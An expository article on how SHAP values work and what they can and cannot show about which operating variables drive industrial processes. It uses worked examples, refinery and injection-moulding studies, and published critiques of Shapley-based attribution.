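# SHAP attributions as evidence of which operating variables drive an industrial process

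## What a SHAP value measures in a regression model

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a trained model's predictions. It divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the model's inputs, and each input's share is its SHAP value. The rule for dividing the difference comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to split a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted the rule to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and named the method SHAP.

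A refinery or smelter logs many quantities, and the models that best predict its output are often too complex to interpret directly. Process engineers use SHAP because it turns such a model into a ranked list of inputs. Whether that list is also a finding about the plant depends on what SHAP values measure.

"Operating variable" here means any quantity that a plant records and an analyst feeds to the model, whether or not anyone can set it. Fuel feed rate and exhaust gas temperature are both operating variables, but only fuel feed rate is also a setting, because an operator can change it directly.

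### The usual plant study

Most plant studies that use SHAP follow the same steps. The analyst collects past records of the operating variables and an outcome of interest, such as energy use, yield or a laboratory measurement of quality. The analyst then trains a regression model (a model whose output is a number) to predict the outcome, and tests it on rows kept out of the training. SHAP gives every input a value on every row. The analyst averages the absolute values for each input and ranks the inputs by this mean absolute SHAP in a bar chart, with the largest at the top. The write-up ends by naming the top few inputs as the "key drivers" of the process.

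Cao, Ji and colleagues, in *Interpretable Soft Sensors using Extremely Randomized Trees and SHAP*, offer a fairly careful specimen. Their plant is the fluid catalytic cracker at the Parkland refinery in Burnaby, British Columbia, a unit that breaks heavy hydrocarbons into lighter ones. The outcome is the temperature at which 90% of the unit's heavy gasoline has distilled, which no instrument there can measure online. Using process knowledge, they chose 10 variables that might affect it, and took 2,076 samples from April 2018 to September 2022. They trained on the first 1,453 and tested on the last 623. Their model averages 100 decision trees, each of which splits the data at partly random points. On the test rows it explained 79% of the variance in the temperature, against 73% for ordinary linear regression. SHAP then put "feature 1" at the top, with higher values going along with higher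 predictions. (The refinery's confidentiality rules hide the real names.)

Cao and colleagues wanted a model that operators would trust, and they do not recommend adjusting feature 1. Other papers have titles that suggest such advice. Devasahayam (2026), in *Interpretable SHAP Analysis of Key Operating Parameters in Methane Dry Reforming*, applies SHAP to a tree-based regression model of a reaction that makes synthesis gas. Readers will probably take "key operating parameters" to mean parameters worth adjusting.

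The word "driver" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. A driver of the model is an input whose changes alter the model's prediction, while a driver of the plant is a variable that alters the real outcome when someone changes it. A variable is often both, but the calculation below applies only to the model.

### Shapley's rule

Suppose $n$ players can form any group $S$, and a function $v(S)$ gives the amount that each group would earn by itself. Together they earn $v(N)$, where $N$ is the set of all players. How much of that total should player $i$ get? Shapley's answer is

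$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is what player $i$ adds by joining a group $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have joined before $i$ when all $n$ players join in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a player adds over all possible joining orders.

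Lundberg and Lee illustrate Shapley's division with a small game in which three men win as many dollars as the best quiz score among them. They score 5, 4 and 0, so they win $5. The best man adds $5 if he arrives before the second-best and $1 if he arrives after him, so he gets the average, $3. The second-best adds either $4 or nothing, so he gets $2. The third man adds nothing in any order and gets nothing. Lundberg and Lee gave this game and a similar puzzle to people recruited online, whose answers agreed much better with Shapley's division than with the two rival methods tested. This is evidence that the rule matches common ideas of fair credit, but it does not show whether fair credit is what a plant engineer needs.

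Shapley derived the formula from axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in its entry *Shapley value*, lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity:

- Efficiency requires the shares of the players who matter to add up to the whole winnings. In Shapley's wording it also covers players who never change any group's earnings, and they get zero.
- Symmetry requires that relabelling the players relabels the shares and does nothing else. Two players who add the same amount to every group therefore get equal shares.
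- Linearity requires that when two games merge into one, each player's share is the sum of the player's shares in the separate games.

Only one rule satisfies all three, and this uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal. The theorem that proves it takes the function $v$ as given. Somebody has to decide what $v$ means in a regression model, whereas in a quiz game it is simply the winnings.

### What it means to know only some of the inputs

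For a prediction, the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. The Shapley formula requires the model's output when only some inputs are present. A regression model trained on ten columns will not run on three, so the analyst needs a rule for filling in the other seven.

The version used throughout this section is marginal SHAP, also called interventional SHAP. It needs a set of rows known as the background data, often the training rows or a sample of them. To find $v(S)$ for the row under study, the software keeps that row's values for the inputs in $S$. It fills in the remaining inputs from a background row, runs the model, and repeats this for each background row. The average of the results is $v(S)$:

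$$v(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\;z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the known values, and $z^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ holds the values of the absent inputs in the $k$-th of $m$ background rows. Taking all the absent inputs from the same background row preserves their relation to each other but not to the known inputs. Conditional SHAP, which fills in values typical of rows with similar known values, gives the same answer in general only when the inputs are independent.

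With no inputs known, every value comes from the background, and $v(\emptyset)$ is simply the average prediction over the background data. This is the baseline, or base value. For the cracker model it was 428.67. With every input known, $v(N)$ is the prediction itself. Efficiency then gives the identity that any SHAP user can check by hand:

$$f(x)=v(\emptyset)+\phi_1+\phi_2+\dots+\phi_n.$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They add two others, missingness (an absent input gets no credit) and consistency. Consistency means that an input's SHAP value cannot fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. They prove that among explanations that add up in this way, only Shapley's rule has all three properties.

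The proof does not specify the filling-in rule or the background data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that the choice of $v$ is often the most consequential one in this kind of attribution and the source of much later disagreement. Two analysts who choose differently can apply the same correct formula to the same model and row and get different values, each correct for the question that analyst asked.

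### A worked example

Take a plant with two switches, $a$ and $b$, each either off (0) or on (1). A model predicts its energy use as

$$f(a,b)=100+10a+20b+8ab.$$

The model predicts 100 units with both switches off. Switch $a$ alone adds 10 units, switch $b$ alone adds 20, and having both on adds 8 more than the sum of the two. In the background data, each switch is on half the time, independently of the other, so the average prediction is $100+5+10+2=117$.

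Now explain the prediction when both switches are on, which is $100+10+20+8=138$. It lies 21 above average, and the 21 has to go somewhere. The formula needs four values of $v$:

- with neither input known, $v=117$;
- with only $a=1$ known, the prediction is 110 or 138 depending on $b$, so $v=124$;
- with only $b=1$ known, it is 120 or 138 depending on $a$, so $v=129$;
- with both known, $v=138$.

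The variables $a$ and $b$ can arrive in either order. If $a$ comes first, it moves the expected prediction from 117 to 124, a step of 7. If $a$ comes second, it moves the expectation from 129 to 138, a step of 9. The SHAP value of $a$ is the average of these steps, 8. For $b$ the steps are 12 and 14, so its SHAP value is 13. As required, $117+8+13=138$.

The same steps for the other three combinations give the full picture:

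| $a$ | $b$ | Prediction | SHAP value of $a$ | SHAP value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | −6 | −11 |
| 1 | 0 | 110 | 6 | −13 |
| 0 | 1 | 120 | −8 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 138 | 8 | 13 |

The mean absolute SHAP is 7 for $a$ and 12 for $b$, so a bar chart would put $b$ on top.

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) relates SHAP values to functional ANOVA, which splits a function into its average, a separate effect for each input, and interactions. The prediction of 138 is 21 above the average, with 7 from $a$ by itself, 12 from $b$ by itself and 2 from their interaction. As the axioms require, SHAP gives each switch half of the interaction, so the SHAP values are 8 for $a$ and 13 for $b$. An engineer who sees only these two values cannot tell that running both adds an extra 8 units.

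Switching $a$ off while $b$ stays on lowers the model's prediction by 18, to 120, so the SHAP value of 8 understates the saving. This is because a SHAP value compares the present row with an average over the background, in which $a$ is already off half the time. (Switching $a$ off moves its own SHAP value from 8 to −8, a drop of 16, and the remaining 2 units come from the SHAP value of $b$, which falls from 13 to 11.) To estimate the effect of switching a variable off, it is simpler and more accurate to run the model with the variable on and then off, and subtract. The result is still the change in the prediction, which may differ from the change in the plant.

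The background data matter just as much. Suppose the plant had kept $b$ on in nine rows out of ten, with $a$ still on half the time. The model is the same, and so is the row under study, with both switches on. The average prediction is now 126.6, and the SHAP values become 8.8 for $a$ and 2.6 for $b$. Over all the rows, the mean absolute SHAP is 8.6 for $a$ and about 4.3 for $b$. The ranking has reversed because $b$ varied less and so accounts for less of the variation in the predictions. If the plant had never turned $b$ off, $b$ would get exactly zero on every row, however strongly the model responds to it.

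### Linear models

The role of variation is easiest to see when the model is a weighted sum,

$$f(x)=c+w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n.$$

Whichever inputs are already known, learning $x_i$ replaces its background average $\bar x_i$ with its actual value and leaves the other terms alone. The step has the same size in every order of arrival, so no averaging is needed:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i).$$

In a linear regression model, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Lundberg and Lee state this as a corollary, but they give the baseline as the intercept $c$. The baseline and the SHAP values add up to the prediction only if the baseline is the average prediction. The average prediction equals $c$ only when the input means, weighted by their coefficients, sum to zero, as they do when the analyst has centred every input at zero.

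Suppose a model adds 3 units of energy for each degree Celsius of furnace temperature, and the temperature in one row is 4 degrees above its average. The SHAP value for temperature in that row is 3 × 4 = 12. If the analyst had recorded the temperature in Fahrenheit, the coefficient would be 1.8 times smaller and the distance from the average 1.8 times larger, so the SHAP value would still be 12. Raw coefficients change with the unit of measurement, which is one reason to prefer SHAP for comparing inputs measured in degrees, tonnes and bars.

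Averaging the sizes over many rows gives

$$\text{mean absolute SHAP of } x_i=|w_i|\times\text{average of } |x_i-\bar x_i|.$$

The length of a variable's bar reflects the product of how strongly the model responds to that variable and how much the variable moves in the data. This is the right quantity for an engineer who asks why the predictions varied over the past four years, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if someone pushed a variable well outside its usual range. The variable that matters most to operators may well have the shortest bar, because they control it so closely that it hardly moves.

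### How software gets the numbers

Computing Shapley values directly from the formula requires $v(S)$ for every subset of inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but the number doubles with each additional input, so 30 inputs have more than a billion. Two methods avoid evaluating every subset, and plant studies use both.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents TreeSHAP, an algorithm that works only for models built from decision trees, the kind used in much of the plant literature. A tree sends each row down a path of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds a number. Only the inputs that appear on a path can decide whether a row ends up at that leaf, so the algorithm never needs to consider subsets of all the inputs at once. As it moves down the tree, it tracks the total weight of the subsets that would reach each leaf. Because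 SHAP values are linear, the values for a model that sums many trees are the sums of the values for the single trees. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, and $M$ inputs, the running time drops from the order of $TL2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$. With 30 inputs and trees six questions deep, this replaces a factor of about a billion with a factor of 36.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) show how much computation TreeSHAP saves. For a dataset of 10,745 hospital visits with 333 inputs, they estimate that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce stable values, and more than three years if they also wanted the interaction between every pair of inputs. TreeSHAP also has no sampling noise, so a second run on the same model gives the same numbers. That guarantee does not extend to a second model trained on the same records.

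Any plant study that uses SHAP's tree explainer should state which mode it ran. According to the SHAP documentation, the explainer can run in an "interventional" mode, which averages over background rows, or in a "tree path dependent" mode. The path-dependent mode can do without a separate background dataset because it uses the number of training rows that went down each branch. The two modes can give different values when inputs are correlated. Cao and colleagues name TreeSHAP as their method but do not state the mode or the background, which makes their ranking harder to reproduce.

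KernelSHAP works for any model, since all it requires is the ability to run the model on chosen inputs. It turns the problem into a regression. Each data point is a subset of inputs, coded as a string of ones (present) and zeros (absent), and the target is $v(S)$, which the software computes by filling in the absent inputs from the background data. A weighted least-squares fit then yields one coefficient per input. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if a subset with $s$ of the $M$ inputs present gets the weight

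$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to match the baseline and the prediction exactly. It is large for subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full, where the effect of a single input is clearest. With ten inputs, a subset of one gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five.

In the energy example, the two shares must add up to 21. Knowing $a$ alone raises the expected prediction by 7 and knowing $b$ alone raises it by 12, for a total of 19. The subsets $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ carry equal weight, so least squares splits the remaining 2 evenly between the two shares, giving 8 and 13, as before.

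With many inputs, KernelSHAP cannot evaluate every subset of them, so it estimates SHAP values from a sample of subsets. Two inputs of similar importance may swap ranks between runs that use different samples. It is worth checking that the ranking stays the same with a larger sample before interpreting it.

### Reading the bar chart and the summary plot

A SHAP bar chart shows each input's mean absolute SHAP value, in the units of the model's output. In the energy example, the bars would be 12 and 7 units long. The bars have no sign, so an input that raises the prediction looks the same as one that lowers it. The chart also doesn't distinguish a small effect on every row from a large effect on a few. Suppose a bypass valve is open in one row out of a hundred, and the model adds 50 units whenever it is open. The valve's mean absolute SHAP value is just under 1, although its SHAP value on the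 affected rows is 49.5. An engineer looking for the cause of rare days with high energy use could easily overlook the valve.

The summary plot, or beeswarm, keeps that information. Each input has a line, and each row of data adds one dot to it at that row's SHAP value. Colour shows whether the input was high (usually red) or low (usually blue) in that row, and dots pile up where many rows have similar SHAP values. Red dots on the right and blue dots on the left mean that high values of the input go with higher predictions. The bypass valve would appear as a dense clump near zero with a few dots far to the right. Lundberg and colleagues found this pattern in a model of death rates built from 14,407 people's records, where medical tests with low average importance mattered a great deal for some individuals.

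In a model with no interactions, rows with the same value of an input get the same SHAP value for that input, so spread among dots of the same colour means that another input is changing the model's response to it. For switch $b$, the rows with $b$ on form two clusters, at 11 and 13, which differ only in whether $a$ was on.

Feature rankings for single rows can differ considerably from the overall ranking. In the cracker model, feature 1 ranked first across the whole dataset. For the 1,000th sample, where the prediction was 432.5, the largest contribution was about 3 units, from feature 5. For the 2,000th sample, it was about 2 units, from feature 7. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions and to the narrower focus of a single explanation. Often there is a simpler sufficient reason, which is that an input near its average in a given row contributes little to that row's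 prediction, however strongly the model responds to it in general.

### Three claims that a ranking may seem to support

"Feed rate is the key driver of energy use" could mean that feed rate moves the model's prediction, that knowing the feed rate helps to predict energy use, or that changing the feed rate would change how much energy the plant uses. These claims need different evidence. SHAP measures how much feed rate moves the model's prediction.

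If an input has a nonzero marginal SHAP value, the model responds to that input. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal SHAP on causal grounds in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a real property of an object from the number entered into the algorithm. The entered number causes the algorithm's output, since anyone can enter a different one and watch the output change. Filling in absent inputs from the background data, without regard to the known inputs, is the right way to average over such changes. They state explicitly that this causal claim holds inside the computer, and they make no assumption about how the real properties affect one another or whether the outcome might cause some of the inputs.

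The SHAP formula does not use measured outcomes, so a SHAP value cannot show whether an input makes the model's predictions more accurate. Suppose the plant's true energy use is $100+20b$, and the terms containing $a$ got into the model through a quirk of the training data. The mean absolute SHAP value of $a$ would still be 7, even though the model would do better without $a$. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) draw a useful distinction between feature importance, which analysts often measure by the accuracy lost when they remove or shuffle an input, and feature attribution, which tracks how the prediction changes with an input. They describe SHAP as combining the two. That seems to overstate what SHAP does, at least in its ordinary form, which can rank inputs by the size of their contributions to the predictions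 but cannot distinguish inputs that improve accuracy from inputs that reduce it.

SHAP can also show whether an input makes predictions more accurate if it is applied to the model's error on each row instead of its prediction. Lundberg and colleagues did this with a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, which they trained on one year of records and ran on the next three. An input recording atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the error at first. It became less useful over time and eventually made the predictions worse, because technology and staffing had changed the length of the procedures that treat the condition. A chart of ordinary SHAP values would have shown little sign of the problem, because the model still responded to that input in the same way.

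Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, found using Bayesian networks that removing a variable with a high Shapley value need not harm a model's predictions. This can happen when variables are redundant. If two thermometers sit side by side and the model relies on one of them, that one gets a high SHAP value. Retraining the model without that thermometer would reduce its accuracy only slightly, because it can use the other one instead.

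An analyst can use the existing data to check whether the inputs that move a model's predictions also make them more accurate. A good score on held-out rows shows that the model as a whole has learned something real, and shuffling one input at a time shows which inputs that score depends on.

The claim about changing the plant is harder to support, because it concerns what would happen under operating conditions that the records may not contain. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, a group that includes some of SHAP's developers, warn about this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true effect of every variable. Their model's top three inputs by SHAP were the discount offered, advertising spend and the number of bugs the customer reported. In the simulation,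 neither advertising nor reporting a bug had any effect on renewal. Keen customers used the product more, so they reported more bugs, and they also renewed more often. Bug reports were therefore useful for prediction, but a manager who used the SHAP ranking to decide what to change would have paid for advertising that had no effect on renewal.

In the simulation, the model did recover the true effect of the regional economy quite well, because the economy varied independently of every other cause of renewal, including unmeasured ones. Dillon and colleagues say such independence is uncommon in naturally occurring data and easier to find where the data include some experiments.

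## Injection moulding: explanations checked against designed experiments

A factory can create the independence that Dillon and colleagues call uncommon if it runs an experiment and decides in advance which settings to change and by how much. Such experiments are fairly cheap in injection moulding because each part takes well under a minute to make. The machine melts plastic, injects it into a mould, holds it under pressure while it shrinks (the packing stage), cools it and ejects the part. In *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality*, Muaz, Sajid and colleagues (2025) used such an experiment to check which of two explanation methods identified the right cause when a part came out too heavy or too light.

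### Six settings and 1,540 parts

The parts were polypropylene and weighed about 12 grams each. Muaz and colleagues varied six settings:

| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing time (s) | 1.03 | 2.03 | 3.03 |
| Packing pressure (bar) | 250 | 400 | 550 |
| Melt temperature (°C) | 220 | 240 | 260 |
| Mould temperature (°C) | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Injection speed (cm³/s) | 11.7 | 17.5 | 23.2 |
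| Cooling time (s) | 3.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |

They followed a central composite design, a standard plan for fitting curved responses with few runs. In 64 of the combinations, each setting took one of two values fairly close to its middle, and together these runs covered every high-low pattern of the six. In another 12, one setting went to its lowest or highest value while the other five stayed at their middles. The last combination had all six at the middle. Each of the 77 combinations ran for 20 cycles, which gives 1,540 parts. (Muaz and colleagues call the design face-centred, a variant with three values per setting, but they list five values for each, which fits the layout described here.)

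The weights in the whole experiment span only about half a gram, so a useful model has to be very accurate. A random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random resamples of the data, had a mean error of 0.0037 grams on the test parts, or roughly 0.8% of the range. A small neural network with hidden layers of eight and four units had a mean error of 0.0051 grams, or roughly 1%. However, the test set held six of the 20 parts from every combination, so the models had already trained on parts made at the same settings. The low errors show that both models learned the weights at the 77 combinations, but the test did not measure their accuracy at settings in between.

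### Two methods, two causes

The first method was SHAP, estimated from a sample of the orders in which inputs can be added. The second was the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how the model's prediction for a single row changes as one input is varied across its range and the others are held at that row's values. Muaz and colleagues ranked the six settings by the standard deviation of their ICE curves and compared this ranking with the ranking by absolute SHAP value for the same part.

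The two rankings often disagreed. The ICE score ranked packing time first for every part, regardless of changes to the other settings, while SHAP ranked it first only when packing time itself had changed.

To decide which was correct, Muaz and colleagues examined the parts made with only one setting moved from its middle value. They assumed the middle values were ideal, which would make the changed setting the main cause of any deviation in weight. SHAP ranked that setting first in every case except cooling time in the random forest. The results held over ten random splits of the data, and the pattern was the same when they replaced weight with a measure of the part's flatness.

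This is good evidence that SHAP can find a known cause, but the test was easier than it appears. SHAP values are relative to the background average, and in this symmetric design each setting's average is its middle value. If the weight rises or falls steadily with each setting, the five settings at their middle values get SHAP values near zero and the sixth gets nearly all of the attribution. The weight does seem to behave that way, since ridge regression, a linear method, came within 0.0056 grams. The test probably failed for cooling time because cooling time hardly affects the weight, so its contribution was too small to distinguish from the forest's errors.

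The ICE score measures how far the prediction could move over a setting's whole range, so it barely depends on the setting's current value. Packing time could change the predicted weight most, so it always ranked first. An operator needs the SHAP ranking to find out why a particular part is heavy, but could well start with packing time if the only aim is to make the next part lighter. Muaz and colleagues concede that adjusting packing time would not be wrong for the weight, but they reasonably worry that correcting the wrong setting would spoil some other quality of the part. They do not report adjusting the machine according to either method's ranking and measuring the next parts.

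They also argue that SHAP did better because the settings interact. In the forest, going from the shortest to the longest packing time changes the predicted weight by 0.49 grams when the melt is at 240 °C, but by only 0.25 grams at 247 °C. Some of that difference may come from the forest itself, because the experiment never combined the extreme packing times with a melt at 247 °C, and where a forest has no data it repeats the values from the nearest region that has some.

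### Why the conditions were favourable

The experimenters set every value according to a plan, so the six settings were exactly uncorrelated and none changed in response to the weight of the previous part. In ordinary production, an operator who sees light parts may lengthen the packing time, so long packing times become associated with light parts in the records. The plan prevents this and leaves little room for a confounder, a common cause of a setting and the weight. Because all six inputs are settings, an operator can change whichever one ranks highest. Under these conditions, an input that drives an accurate model's predictions very likely drives the process too.

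The experiment still had two weaknesses. First, to save time, the team grouped runs with the same mould and melt temperatures, so a slow drift in the material or room conditions could be mistaken for a temperature effect. Second, the settings were uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one was at an extreme, the other five were at their middle values. Marginal SHAP combines values from different rows, so it evaluates the model on pairs of extreme settings that the team never moulded.

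Rottenwalter, Tilly and Owolabi (2025), in *Improving Industrial Injection Molding Processes with Explainable AI for Quality Classification*, had no such way to settle disagreements. They recorded 1,171 cycles of a machine making small plastic boxes, and an experienced operator judged the quality of each box. They too varied several settings on purpose, but their model's inputs were 19 signals recorded during the cycle. They trained the model ten times and applied SHAP and two other explanation methods, LIME and Grad-CAM. SHAP ranked the final position of the ejector among the most important signals in all ten runs, LIME in four and Grad-CAM in three. SHAP never ranked contact force among the most important signals, but Grad-CAM did in five runs.

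Rottenwalter and colleagues wanted to know which sensors a poorly equipped machine could do without, and retraining on fewer signals is a reasonable way to check that. With the nine signals that the three methods chose most often, mean accuracy rose from 87% to 91%, but accuracy varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 11 and 6 percentage points) that the gain could be chance. The study did not test which signals caused bad boxes.

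### The same SHAP value on both sides of an optimum

Even in a perfect experiment with a perfect model, a SHAP value does not tell an operator which way to turn a setting. Suppose the yield of a process depends on one setting $x$:

$$\text{yield}=100-(x-5)^2,$$

and the background data spread $x$ evenly from 0 to 10. The average of $(x-5)^2$ over that range is 25/3, or 8.33, so the average yield is 91.67. With only one input, its SHAP value is the whole difference between the prediction and the average:

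$$\phi(x)=8.33-(x-5)^2.$$

| $x$ | Yield | SHAP value | Effect of raising $x$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | −0.67 | +5 |
| 4 | 99 | +7.33 | +1 |
| 5 | 100 | +8.33 | −1 |
| 6 | 99 | +7.33 | −3 |
| 8 | 91 | −0.67 | −7 |

The SHAP value is +7.33 at both $x=4$ and $x=6$, yet raising $x$ increases the yield at the first point and reduces it at the second. The size of the SHAP value also doesn't show how much adjusting $x$ matters. Among the five rows in the table, it is largest at $x=5$, where the yield is already at its maximum, and close to zero at $x=2$ and $x=8$, where adjusting $x$ matters far more. A bar chart would show a single bar of length about 6.4, the mean absolute SHAP value over $x$ from 0 to 10.

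As with the two switches, the SHAP value compares the present row with the average. The response curve shows directly how the prediction would change if the engineer raised $x$. For a model with several inputs, this is the row's ICE curve. Muaz and colleagues reduced that curve to its standard deviation, which did worse in their comparison, but the curve itself is the better tool for choosing an adjustment. The standard deviation, like the SHAP value, is the same at $x=4$ and $x=6$.

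SHAP values from many rows can recover some of this. A plot of $\phi$ against $x$ for all the rows would trace the yield curve, shifted down by 91.67. If the model had interactions, the points would scatter, and the engineer would still have to work out which ones apply to the plant's current state.

The curve also shows how the injection moulding test could have gone wrong. If part weight had peaked at the middle of a setting's range, that setting could have received a large SHAP value even for parts made with it unchanged.

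### A limit on every way of reading the values

Perhaps a cleverer rule for interpreting SHAP values would recover the direction of the effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that, for a broad class of models, no rule can do so reliably. They consider a user who has one row of data and wants to choose between two descriptions of how the prediction behaves when one input moves by up to $\delta$ in either direction. The descriptions might be "it rises" and "it falls", or "it changes" and "it stays flat". The user may apply any rule, even a random one, but may use only the attribution. The theorem needs four conditions:

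- The attributions satisfy efficiency, which Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness.
- If the model is a plain sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. They call this linearity.
- The background data include values of the input that lie outside the $\delta$ neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that follow either description near the row and bend freely elsewhere, in straight pieces.

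SHAP meets the first two conditions, and neural networks of moderate size meet the last. Let the specificity of a rule be its lowest chance of being right among all models that fit the first description, and let its sensitivity be its lowest chance among all models that fit the second. Then

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives a sum of 1 (½ + ½), as does always answering "it rises" (1 + 0). No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher sum.

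The proof works by changing the model far from the row being explained. Suppose a second process has the same yield curve between $x=3$ and $x=5$, but its yield elsewhere averages about 99.1. Its overall average is 99, so the SHAP value at $x=4$ drops from 7.33 to 0, although raising $x$ by 1 still adds exactly 1 to the yield. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution, a rich enough class of models contains one with both.

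This is a worst-case guarantee, so it does not mean that half of all conclusions drawn from SHAP are wrong. It is also consistent with the injection moulding result, because finding which setting moved away from its average is not a question about what happens near the current point. Decision trees predict in flat steps, so they do not strictly meet the fourth condition, but an analyst could apply the same construction to them by altering only the distant steps.

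Attributions can also mislead for simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues explained predictions at $x=1$ for models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For some choices of background data, the attribution and the slope of the curve had different signs in between a quarter and a half of the models.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and checked SHAP against how the predictions changed when they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because their rule took a high SHAP value to mean that raising the input raises the prediction. That rule fails even for a linear model, where an input with a positive coefficient gets a negative SHAP value whenever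 it is below its mean. Dividing the SHAP value by the input's signed difference from its mean would recover the coefficient. They chose the rule because people use it in practice, and their experiment is a good reason to stop using it.

Their remedy is to run the model at many nearby points. Suppose that the prediction cannot change by more than $L$ units per unit of input, and that the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random queries for a single input, a simple test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real change with probability at least

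$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If the fraction is 0.2, 20 queries are enough for 99%. The number of queries needed grows steeply when inputs have to move together. In an example with ten inputs and a demanding threshold, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. Operators usually change one setting at a time, and drawing a response curve for a single setting takes very few queries.

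### Rankings that put an irrelevant input first

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue, more fundamentally, that even exact SHAP values can rank the inputs to a single prediction in the wrong order. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) judges SHAP against a definition of relevance from logic. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that, when fixed at their current values, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other inputs take. A set is minimal if dropping any input from it would lose that guarantee. Inputs that belong to no such set are irrelevant.

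Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A regression tree has two on-off inputs, and all four combinations are equally likely:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the prediction stays at 1 as long as input 1 stays on, whatever the value of input 2. The average prediction is 0.75. Learning input 1 first raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1, and learning it second lowers it from 1.25 to 1, so its SHAP value is the average of +0.25 and −0.25, which is zero. Input 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. Input 2 therefore gets all the credit, although input 1 alone determines this prediction. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé extend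 the example by changing the predictions in the first two rows, and can give input 2 any score while input 1 stays at zero.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) collects earlier constructed examples, including cases where irrelevant inputs have nonzero Shapley values, relevant inputs have Shapley values of zero, or irrelevant inputs rank above relevant ones.

A defender of SHAP can fairly answer that 0.25 is the correct share for input 2 in a comparison with the average, because someone who knew only that input 2 was on would expect a higher prediction. Input 1 gets zero because two real effects cancel. On this view, the arithmetic is sound and the examples show people misreading SHAP. But a plant engineer who takes the "most important" input to be the one to change would misread it in the same way.

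The definition of relevance can also be disputed. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the suggestion that explanations should be the smallest possible sets of inputs, and proves that an input irrelevant under the original definition is still irrelevant under this one. A bigger difficulty for regression is that relevance depends on the tolerance within which two predictions count as the same. In the example, input 2 is irrelevant only if the tolerance is below 0.5. With a tolerance of 1, fixing input 2 at "on" is also enough to keep the prediction close to its current value, so input 2 becomes relevant. The definition also counts every combination of inputs, including ones that a plant would never run.

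No one knows how often such misrankings occur in practice. Létoffé and colleagues ran the SHAP software on every possible row of six small decision trees and found 43 mismatches in 112 rows, but the critics had already used these trees as case studies of the problem.

### Proposed repairs

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's rule and attribute the problem to the function $v$, the expected prediction when only some inputs are known. Their simplest fix replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction is close to the one being explained and 0 otherwise, then runs SHAP as usual. This removed all 43 mismatches with negligible extra computation. They acknowledge that the fix is not guaranteed to work, because exact SHAP values can also be misleading for models with yes-or-no outputs.

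A stricter version sets $v(S)=1$ only if fixing the inputs in $S$ guarantees a similar prediction. In the regression tree, input 1 then gets a score of 1 and input 2 gets 0, and in general an input gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Computing these scores is intractable for some kinds of model that ordinary SHAP handles efficiently, so Marques-Silva and colleagues offer a method of estimating them. The scores are also never negative, which makes them less useful for adjusting a plant. On the yield curve, with a tolerance of one unit, $x$ would get a score of 1 at both $x=4$ and $x=6$, so the operator could not tell from the score whether to raise or lower $x$.

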